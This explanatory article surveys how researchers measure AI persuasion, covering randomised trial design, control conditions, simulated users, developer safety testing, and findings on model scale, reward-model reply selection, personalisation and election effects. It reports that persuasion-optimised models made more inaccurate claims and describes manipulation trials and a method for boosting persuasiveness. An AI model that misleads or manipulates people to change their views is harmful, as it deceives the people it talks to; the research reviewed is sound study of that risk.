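Most of the good evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments that randomly choose who talks to a chatbot. To tell whether the chatbot changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what that person would have thought without it. They can't observe this for an individual, but random assignment lets them estimate it for a group.

### The standard experiment

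Each participant rates a statement, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Software then randomly assigns some participants to talk to a model instructed to argue one side, and the rest, the control group, to do something else for a few minutes. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment spreads age, politics and stubbornness about evenly across the groups, so if their final ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the conversation is the likely cause.

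The estimated average effect is the difference between the two groups' mean final ratings:

$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{Y}_{\text{chat}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

In an invented experiment, a chat group and a control group of 200 people each start from an average score of 48. Afterwards the chat group averages 60 and the control group 50. The effect is 10 points rather than 12, because the control group rose by 2 points without any persuasion.

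Ten points on a 100-point scale is hard to compare with half a point on a five-point scale, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation $s$, which measures how widely opinions are spread. If $s$ is 28, then

$$d = \frac{\hat{\tau}}{s} = \frac{10}{28} \approx 0.36$$

If opinions follow a bell curve, the average member of the chat group agrees more strongly than about 64 per cent of the control group.

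The estimate's standard error is $28\sqrt{1/200 + 1/200} = 2.8$ points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4.5 to 15.5. Adjusting for people's first ratings narrows the interval. If their first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment removes 64 per cent of the variance, which narrows the interval almost as much as tripling the number of participants would.

An experiment needs far more participants to compare two chatbots than to compare one chatbot with no chatbot. With the same spread of opinion and no adjustment, it would need about 3,000 people per group to detect a two-point difference reliably. This is one reason the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used over 76,000 participants to compare 19 models on more than 700 political issues.

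In many experiments the model argues against whatever the participant already thinks. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, score each person's change as

$$(b_{\text{post}} - b_{\text{pre}}) \cdot s$$

where $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{post}}$ are the two ratings and $s$ (here a sign, not a standard deviation) is 1 if the model argued for the statement and −1 if it argued against. Someone who falls from 80 to 70 and someone who rises from 20 to 30 both score 10. There is a trap in this. People rarely give exactly the same rating twice, and a person who first answered 5 has more room to go up than down. The formula counts that drift as persuasion. The control group drifts too, so subtracting its change removes the error, but a before-and-after comparison without a control group leaves it in.

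An average shift of 10 points can mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a fifth of the group moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Moore and colleagues asked people for a new rating after each of the model's messages, then used k-means to sort the records into two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster hardly changed their ratings, while the 40 in the other changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted partly back. Because k-means returns as many clusters as one asks for, this is weak evidence for two distinct types of people, but it is better evidence that the average describes few of them well.

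Random assignment can also be incomplete in practice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human advisers with AI ones, which required a second participant to be online at the same time. If the software found no partner within three minutes, it gave the participant an AI adviser instead. This happened to 66 of the 141 people in the AI group, who had therefore waited longer and had perhaps signed up at a quieter hour. If such people are more impatient or more trusting than others, that difference will also affect the comparison between human and AI advisers.

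### Points, percentages and odds

Newspapers tend to report how many people changed sides, which requires dividing the scale in two. In the invented example, suppose anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. If opinions follow a bell curve, half the control group and 64 per cent of the chat group support the statement, so the same 10-point effect appears as a difference of 14 percentage points.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report their results both ways in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 people to a chatbot, a human campaign advertisement or a placebo. The chatbots argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that a state charges its residents, and against raising the US federal minimum wage to 15 dollars an hour. Some chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade, and others received an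 "information prompt" that told them to rely on facts.

| Effect compared with placebo | On the five-point scale | In the share taking the persuader's side |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, all chatbots | 0.569 | 20.3 percentage points |
| Immigration, human advertisement | 0.415 | 13.5 percentage points |
| Minimum wage, all chatbots | 0.519 | 13.6 percentage points |
| Immigration, plain prompt | 0.556 | 21.0 percentage points |
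| Immigration, information prompt | 0.581 | 19.6 percentage points |

The chatbots did about 10 per cent better on immigration than on the minimum wage when measured on the full scale, but about 50 per cent better when measured by the share of participants who took their side. Participants' starting views probably explain this difference. They began near the middle on immigration, at 2.83 out of 5, but strongly favoured the higher minimum wage, at 4.15. Someone who moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" shifts by a full point on the scale but stays on the same side.

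The two-way split even reverses a ranking, since the information prompt leads on the full scale but trails in the share of supporters. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, but a reader who saw only one measure might conclude that facts help, or that they hurt. Chen and colleagues chose the split before collecting the data, which at least rules out picking the more favorable measure after seeing the results.

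Some papers instead report an *odds ratio*, which is one group's odds divided by the other's. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the invented example, the odds of support are 1 in the control group and 64/36, or about 1.8, in the chat group. A newspaper could truthfully report that the odds rose by almost 80 per cent, although support rose only from 50 to 64 per cent.

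*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-playing exercise that takes people through a language model's training and is meant to make them harder to persuade. People who did the exercise had 42 per cent lower odds of being persuaded by an AI afterwards (an odds ratio of 0.58). The drop in the share of people persuaded depends on how often the persuasion works without the exercise. A success rate of 50 per cent would fall to 37 per cent, and a rate of 10 per cent would fall to 6 per cent. The result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.045).

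Headline figures may also come from a subgroup. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a shift of 25 percentage points from an experiment with almost 77,000 British participants. That figure covers one model optimised for persuasion and only the people who initially opposed its position. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) describes the same research and gives 12 to 16 points for leading models. People who already agree have little room to move, so leaving them out raises the average.

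### What the control group does

Experimenters measure an effect by comparison with a control condition, which they choose. Chen and colleagues' placebo group watched an unrelated 30-second video or, in some cases, saw a blank page because a technical fault kept the advertisement against the minimum wage from appearing. The researchers counted the people who should have seen the advertisement as placebo participants. With such a control, the measured effect includes everything about the conversation, even the several minutes people spent thinking about the topic.

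Giving the control group an unrelated chat makes the comparison stricter. Participants in Moore and colleagues' control group might rate the statement about social media but talk with the model about whether dogs are better than cats. Both groups chat with a model, so the novelty of doing so cannot explain a difference between them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so the difference between groups measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

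Using a human advertisement as the control reduces Chen and colleagues' immigration effect from 20.3 percentage points to 6.8. The smaller figure may be what a campaign manager needs when deciding where to spend money, but it is less useful for explaining why the chatbots did better, because the advertisement lasted 43 seconds, enough for roughly a hundred spoken words, while the chatbots typed a median of 614. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) included a condition that limited the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, to separate skill from volume.

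Borrowing a control group from another study is cheaper but riskier. Chen and colleagues lost their own minimum-wage advertisement, so they used the result of an earlier experiment in which a similar advertisement moved 9.7 per cent of viewers. The earlier participants differed somewhat from the new sample in their politics and other characteristics, and weighting them to resemble it reduced the advertisement's estimated effect to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect of 13.6 points is 1.4 times the unadjusted figure and 2.3 times the adjusted one, so the adjustment affects the comparison more than the choice of chatbot does.

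The right control also depends on what people would otherwise do. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes trials with 2,858 people in which talking to an AI improved political knowledge as much as searching the web did. If the control group had been given no information, the AI would have seemed unusually effective at teaching.

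### Participants, dropout and timing

Most of these experiments recruit participants through Prolific or similar websites, and the participants read and reply because they are paid to. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the model, but few people would reply that many times to a political chatbot that contacted them unasked. The samples may also react differently from the public. Chen and colleagues found larger effects when models argued for the liberal side, and they list the make-up of Prolific's membership as one possible reason.

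Outside a survey, many people never open the message, so researchers report the *intent-to-treat effect*, the average effect on everyone assigned to the treatment, whether or not it reached them. Suppose a campaign sends 1,000 people a link to a chatbot, 300 open it, and their opinions move by 10 points. If the link has no effect on the other 700, the intent-to-treat effect is 3 points. Dividing 3 by 0.3, the share who opened the link, gives the 10-point effect on those who opened it. Comparing the 300 directly with the whole control group would be misleading, because people who open political links are probably more curious or more opinionated than people who don't. In a paid survey almost everyone receives the treatment, so the two effects are nearly equal. A survey result should therefore be compared with a campaign's effect on people who opened the link, but the intent-to-treat effect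 is the better guide to what a campaign is likely to achieve overall.

Intent-to-treat analysis also applies when a chatbot doesn't follow its instructions. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, Claude once refused to persuade a participant and discussed both sides instead. This kind of analysis keeps that participant in Claude's group, since refusals are part of using the model.

Dropout can bias the results of a randomised experiment if it differs between groups. Participants who find the chatbot irritating may quit before the final question, leaving the more receptive ones. In the 2025 experiment, between 1.4 and 2.0 per cent of final answers were missing in the chatbot groups, against 0.25 per cent in the placebo group. This imbalance is too small to matter much. Even if every missing person in the immigration experiment had given the least favourable answer, Claude's effect would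 fall only from about 22 percentage points to about 20.

*Demand effects*, in which participants answer to please the researchers, are harder to rule out. In a sample conversation published by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot introduces itself as an AI designed to "discuss and persuade". A few minutes later, participants see the same question again and can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. Some may give that answer, while others may resist because they dislike being persuaded, so the bias could go in either direction. Comparing them with a group that has an unrelated chat does not remove the bias, because no one in that group has been pushed towards an answer.

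Measuring what people do helps distinguish persuasion from politeness, because agreeing just to be polite then costs them money. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to commit money in line with their final view, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted real donations to Save the Children. But donations are an imperfect measure of belief, because people may give to end an awkward conversation, or change their minds about a policy without ever acting on it.

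Chen and colleagues, like most researchers, asked participants for their final opinions immediately after the conversation, when the effect is near its peak. Moore and colleagues followed participants from message to message and found that some were already moving back toward their original opinions before the chat ended.

### Tests without human participants

Trials on people are slow. Chen and colleagues first tested the leading models of August 2025, but developers had released new ones by November, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 6,157 people. Their paper appeared in March 2026, and newer models have since overtaken all seven that it covers. Results also do not transfer easily from one model to another. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies whose results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic and whether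 the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

Developers therefore rely heavily on cheaper tests. Gausen, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, orders the options roughly by cost. In the cheapest, testers give a model a fixed set of questions asking for help with influencing someone and record whether it refuses. The others, in order of increasing cost, are automated conversations with a simulated user, attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave, analysis of real chat logs, and randomised trials. The two cheapest are the most common.

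A fixed question set can run overnight on every new version of a model and reveal a sudden drop in refusals. Other sets, such as DarkBench, check for particular habits, including flattery and tricks that keep a user talking. But these tests examine only the model's responses, not their effect on people. Gausen points out that how persuasive an argument is depends on who reads it and what they already believe. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

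That finding is especially relevant to manipulation. A change of opinion doesn't by itself show whether someone was manipulated, because an honest argument may have changed their mind just as much. Researchers also have to examine the messages, and when there are thousands of conversations, they usually use another model to do this.

Such a *model judge* receives a transcript with written criteria and returns a label or a score. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini compare small batches of conversations and suggest what made some more persuasive, which led to a list of ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy. A human assistant checked 100 of them, and the two sets of ratings correlated on all ten strategies, though less strongly on vaguer ones such as "collaborative framing". This agreement is reasonable evidence that the labels are meaningful, but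 it doesn't show that a strategy works, because a chatbot may suggest signing a petition only after the person has begun to agree.

Some tests replace the person being persuaded with a simulated user, usually a language model given an opinion and instructed to react as a human would. Moore and colleagues found that these simulated users are persuaded too easily, even by a deliberately naive persuader. This may be another form of the sycophancy that post-training encourages.

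The researchers built an alternative that keeps a record of beliefs outside the language model. For each statement, they drew a small network of related beliefs, such as "short-form feeds reduce attention span" for the statement about social media. One program breaks each incoming message into separate claims and estimates which beliefs each claim supports or undermines. A second step uses Bayes-style updates to raise or lower the probabilities of those beliefs, and so of the statement itself. A language model then puts the updated beliefs into words.

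A GPT-5.4 judge scored the resulting conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, against 80 for real people and about 65 for ordinary simulated users. The judge and the model that writes the simulated replies belong to the same family, so the near-tie with real people deserves some caution. The choice of simulator also changed which leading models ranked as most persuasive, so a company's ranking of its models with simulated users may reflect the simulator as much as the models.

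*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested models' persuasion first on a rational bot, which responds only to relevant information, and then on human participants playing a role with assigned preferences. The bot gives tighter control, while people can also respond to emotion or authority. A model that does better with people than with the bot is probably relying on rhetoric that the bot ignores.

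### Models as stand-ins for human subjects

Simulated users are part of a wider practice in social science of using language models in place of survey participants. Earlier results were encouraging but uneven. According to the literature review in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), simulations may predict the direction of an effect but not its strength. This is a serious shortcoming for studying persuasion, where hardly anyone doubts the direction of the effect.

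Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three comments per topic from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, and then rated their views again. The researchers gave six models the same comments and a description of each participant, including personality, demographics and first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating.

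The models made large errors in predicting individuals' ratings, though only Llama-3.3-70B was clearly biased in one direction. GPT-5-Mini's predictions were the closest to the human ratings on average, within about 0.01 points on the five-point scale, because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Its predictions for individuals were typically off by 0.82 points, the second-worst result. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest individual error, 0.64 points, ahead of larger and more expensive models.

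The models all chose the neutral answer too often. They also changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Most people kept their first opinion. The models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Without a participant's real first rating, they could not predict the second at all, and adding demographic details did not make up for the missing rating. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors will build up in simulations of social networks, where each round of discussion starts from the opinions the models produced in the previous round.

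*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) helps explain the poor ranking of comments. It used the same forum, where the person who started a discussion can confirm that a reply changed their view. Models and people agreed on the strongest signs of a persuasive reply, but the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Every model was harder to persuade when asked to judge as an observer instead of playing the person who started the discussion, so rewording the instructions can change the result even when the argument stays the same.

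Giving models political roles also causes problems. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, asked six small open models how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. For tweets that used techniques such as name-calling or appeals to fear, changing one word in the prompt, so that the models answered as a "right-leaning" social media user instead of a "typical" one, raised the average answer from 2.1 to 3.4 out of 5. The study has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether real right-leaning users would answer this way, and a campaign that tested its messages on such models would be relying on a stereotype.

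*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) proposes a more modest use of models, which seems safer. Models answer a questionnaire first, and researchers read the models' reasoning to find questions that different groups might interpret differently. The questionnaire then goes to people, whose answers are the actual results.

### What developers test before release

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a type of document that AI companies publish with most major models, described experiments testing how well the model persuades people. For text, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chats with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI was not more persuasive overall but did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, and OpenAI rated the risk as medium by a narrow margin. For voice, it surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states without close Senate races. AI audio clips were 78 per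 cent as persuasive as human ones, and AI conversations were 65 per cent as persuasive as human conversations. Little of either effect remained a week later.

These tests measured real changes of opinion, used a demanding human benchmark and included a follow-up, which many academic studies lack. But they made only twelve comparisons, and a company's choice of topics and writers can affect the outcome. In the system cards for its o1 models later that year, OpenAI also used tests that were easier to run. In one, human raters compared the models' replies on ChangeMyView with replies by people. In another, one model played a con artist trying to get money out of a second model. Ratings show which argument people find more convincing, but not whether it changed their minds. The con-artist test has a weakness common to all tests with simulated users, because a model may hand over money too easily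 when the loss isn't real.

Google has continued to run trials on people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, and the tests behind it became part of Akbulut and colleagues' study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The trials can show whether a model with a hidden goal changes what people believe and do, but they can't test for serious harm because causing it would be unethical. The researchers also gave the model its goal, so the results are little evidence of whether it would pursue one unprompted.

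OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked category of severe risk in April 2025. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, lists the tracked categories as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI still tests related behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes mental-health conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad answers, and checks on whether the model misleads people about its coding work or about a broken search tool. These tests can reveal harmful replies and false reports, but they do not measure whether the model changes a person's opinion.

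Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. This is probably partly because persuasion is harder to test. A computer can check a proof or a break-in within minutes, whereas a persuasion trial needs thousands of people whose minds can still be changed.

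## What makes a model persuasive, and how it compares with people

A campaign that wants a more persuasive chatbot can choose a larger model, train it further to persuade, give it information about the person it is talking to, or instruct it to argue in a particular way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested all four methods on 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues.

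Participants gave ratings from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of 2 to 10 turns, and explained the first rating in writing. They could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effects below are differences from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
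|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power | 10.6 points | +1.59 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | 8.6 points | +3.50 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 7.3 points | +2.32 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 9.8 points | +0.63 |
| Instruction to argue with information | 8.34 points | +2.26 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 points | +0.43 |

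Models were more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but its studies were smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points.

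### Model size and post-training

Larger models persuade better, but the gain comes slowly. If $C$ is the amount of computation in pre-training, the line that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted to their results is

$$\text{effect} = a + 1.59\,\log_{10} C$$

Each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13), and a doubling adds about half a point.

The cleanest evidence for this comes from the open models, because the researchers gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The slope among these models was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained using their own undisclosed methods, the slope was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness.

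The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two directly, the newer version led by 3.50 points, more than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both probably much larger. The researchers attribute the jump to post-training because they assume that the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

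### A reward model that chooses the reply

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Their simplest method was to fine-tune open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A reward model worked better. The kind used in RLHF predicts raters' choices, but Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a conversation would move a person's opinion. They used 56,283 conversations for which they knew the outcome, and they left the parameters of the language model doing the talking alone. At every turn the system went through three steps:

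1. The language model wrote at least 12 different replies to the participant's latest message (20 in the last experiment).
2. The reward model took the conversation so far, together with each candidate reply, and predicted how persuasive the result would be.
3. The software sent the reply with the highest prediction and discarded the others.

If $h$ is the conversation so far, $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the candidate replies and $R$ is the reward model's prediction, the participant receives

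$$r^* = \arg\max_{r_i} R(h, r_i)$$

The benefit depends on how much the candidates differ. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it, so writing more candidates soon stops helping much. If the candidates are nearly alike, the standard deviation is tiny and the best one is hardly better than the rest.

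The method added 2.32 points to open models but only 0.63 to commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavy post-training makes a company's model more consistent, which leaves less variation for the reward model to select from. They also used it to select only among replies written under the same instructions, so a persuader who used it to select among different styles of argument might gain more.

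The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with modest computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That is plausible, but their reward model was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o, and training it required tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after. A propagandist would need substitutes for both the commercial model and the conversation data.

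### Information about the listener

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a model's arguments made them only slightly more persuasive. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. This bears on many people's main fear about AI persuasion, that a model will use what it knows about someone to find the argument that works on them. The researchers tested three methods. They added the participant's first rating and written explanation to the model's prompt. They fine-tuned models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine further details, such as age, education and party. They also gave all of this information to the reward model that chose replies.

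Personalisation can only help if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose that half of an audience moves 10 points on hearing argument A and 8 on hearing argument B, and the other half does the reverse. Using A for everyone moves the audience 9 points on average, and giving each person their best argument moves it 10, so even perfect knowledge of the audience adds only one point. If everyone responds best to A, it adds nothing. The small measured effect is consistent with people differing in how far they move but mostly responding to the same arguments. It probably also reflects the conversational format, because any chatbot can learn a good deal about a person's concerns from their replies, without a separate file.

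Other researchers have put more weight on personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite as examples a randomised trial of GPT-4 in conversation by Salvi and colleagues, and *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* by Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024). In one of Matz and colleagues' experiments, participants judged AI-written political messages more persuasive when the messages suited their ideology, and were willing to give more money to the politicians who used them. With each standard deviation increase in how liberal a participant was, the politician with the liberal message gained about 2 dollars out of 100 over the one with the conservative message. Most of the effect came from messages about fairness and loyalty.

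These results conflict less than they seem to. Matz and colleagues asked people how persuasive a message was and what they would donate, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether opinions changed. The comparisons also differ. A message written for liberals may persuade liberal readers more than one written for conservatives partly because the conservative message puts them off. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised arguments with ordinary ones, which is closer to the choice a campaign faces. Argyle and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no clear advantage for customised messages over a generic one.

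Detecting a two-point difference took about 3,000 people per group in the earlier invented example. Detecting a difference of 0.43 points would take about 65,000 per group, or fewer if the analysis adjusted for first ratings. Most studies of personalisation are far too small to detect such an effect. They will usually find nothing, and if the true effect is this small, those that do find a clear benefit have probably overestimated it. A gain of half a point could still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people, but changing the chatbot's instructions would produce a gain about five times as large.

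### Facts, and how many of them are true

In each conversation, the model followed one of eight randomly chosen sets of instructions. One set told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to use stories, appeals to the participant's own moral values, or *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. The most effective set, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction, which shows that these models used them badly, though the techniques may still work when people use them.

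To see why information worked, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim in the conversations, true or false, and it found 466,769. Professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. The researchers call the number of claims in a conversation its *information density*, and later *claim density*, although it is not adjusted for length. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

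A second model with access to web search rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. It put 81 per cent of them above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Its ratings also agreed well with those of the professionals, with a correlation of 0.84. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5 fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 in another.
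- The reward model reduced the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 percentage points.
- The newer GPT-4o was about 12.5 points less accurate than the older one that it outperformed.

By contrast, imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion unchanged. Newer models were not reliably more truthful, since GPT-3.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 points lower than that of GPT-4.5, which came out more than two years later.

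Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information. The combination shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Its conversations contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30 per cent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. Conversations in the average condition contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

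The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make up information, it made somewhat more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary information instruction, but it was no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. Across the other conditions, too, inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The likeliest explanation for the errors is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. This is more hopeful than the trade-off itself suggests, because a model with better knowledge or a search tool might make as many claims with fewer errors. However, a company that trains a model only to persuade has no particular reason to reduce those errors.

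### Candidates in real elections

Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policies. Lin and colleagues tested this in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, which *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes and assesses. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model was told to stay polite and factual and to fit its arguments to each participant's stated political preferences. Support for the candidate it argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100.

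Most of the movement came from people who opposed the candidate the model supported. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris model moved almost four points towards her, Smithsonian magazine reports, while Harris supporters moved less towards Trump. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots changed candidate ratings by about ten points. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also found double-digit effects. The effects were probably smaller in the American presidential race because people already knew a lot about Trump and Harris and had firm views of both.

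Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two numbers measure different things, since a voter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

Facts again seemed to help. Lin and colleagues rated the conversations for 27 strategies, and supplying factual information was among the best predictors of success. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about personality. Emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were less common and worked less well. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that participants found factual chatbots more persuasive than those that told good stories. Most of the claims were accurate,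 but in every country the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, even though they were instructed to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven, so a persuader may unintentionally spread more falsehoods for one side than the other.

Chen and colleagues compared their chatbots directly with campaign material and found the chatbots more persuasive, though a person who can reply is harder to beat than a short advertisement. An earlier experiment in a similar setting had found no significant difference between human persuasion and Claude 3.5, so the gap may be recent. The companies' models ranked in nearly the same order in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments. In the November 2025 round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7 per cent of people to its side, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8.

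### A contest with expert persuaders

An early meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, published in 2023, found AI no more persuasive than human communicators on average. Tadepalli describes a later meta-analysis in which results varied too widely for an average to be very informative. Most comparisons also tested AI against ordinary people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) sought better opponents and gave them reasons to try hard.

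The researchers ran four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, each participant gave an opinion on one of ten British policy questions, and software then connected them to a person or a model without telling them which. The median conversation took 14 minutes. The six models came from four companies and included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all with the information instruction from the 2025 trials. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

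| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and prizes | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 for the best tenth | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation; top prize £1,000 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; top prize £1,000 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
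| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; top prize £1,000 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The selected laypeople qualified through a tournament in which 1,154 people tried to persuade strangers in 9,475 conversations over three weeks and four rounds. The researchers invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy questions by vote and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

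The debaters earned a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI, and matching it would have earned them £15 each time. Laziness is therefore a poor explanation for their result. The canvassers had no such bonus and no paid time to prepare, so their lower score doesn't show that they are worse persuaders than debaters.

An average can hide a few people who beat the machine, and the researchers looked for them. Their best estimate for any individual, a debater, was 9.9 points, or 4.0 below the AI. This method pulls extreme results towards the group's average, because a persuader with only a couple of dozen conversations can look brilliant by luck. Pulling them in also makes it harder for anyone to finish above the AI. Without the adjustment, 3 of 318 results were significantly above the AI's by the usual standard. If every persuader had really been the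 AI's equal, chance alone would have produced about 16. (Debaters who returned for a second round count twice in the 318.)

The AI led on all ten questions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who had opposed its position, 48 per cent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. The lead was smaller among people who already leaned towards the persuader's side, perhaps because their views could not shift as far in that direction.

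Some of the rules favoured the AI. To keep people from secretly using a chatbot, the software blocked copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for an answer. A professional who works by text would normally have prepared paragraphs to paste. All the conversations were between strangers, so the result may not hold for a friend or a family doctor. It also doesn't cover speech, which canvassers use for much of their work.

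### Donations to Save the Children

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 18 canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus after the conversation and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They chose this charity to suit the canvassers, whose company, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

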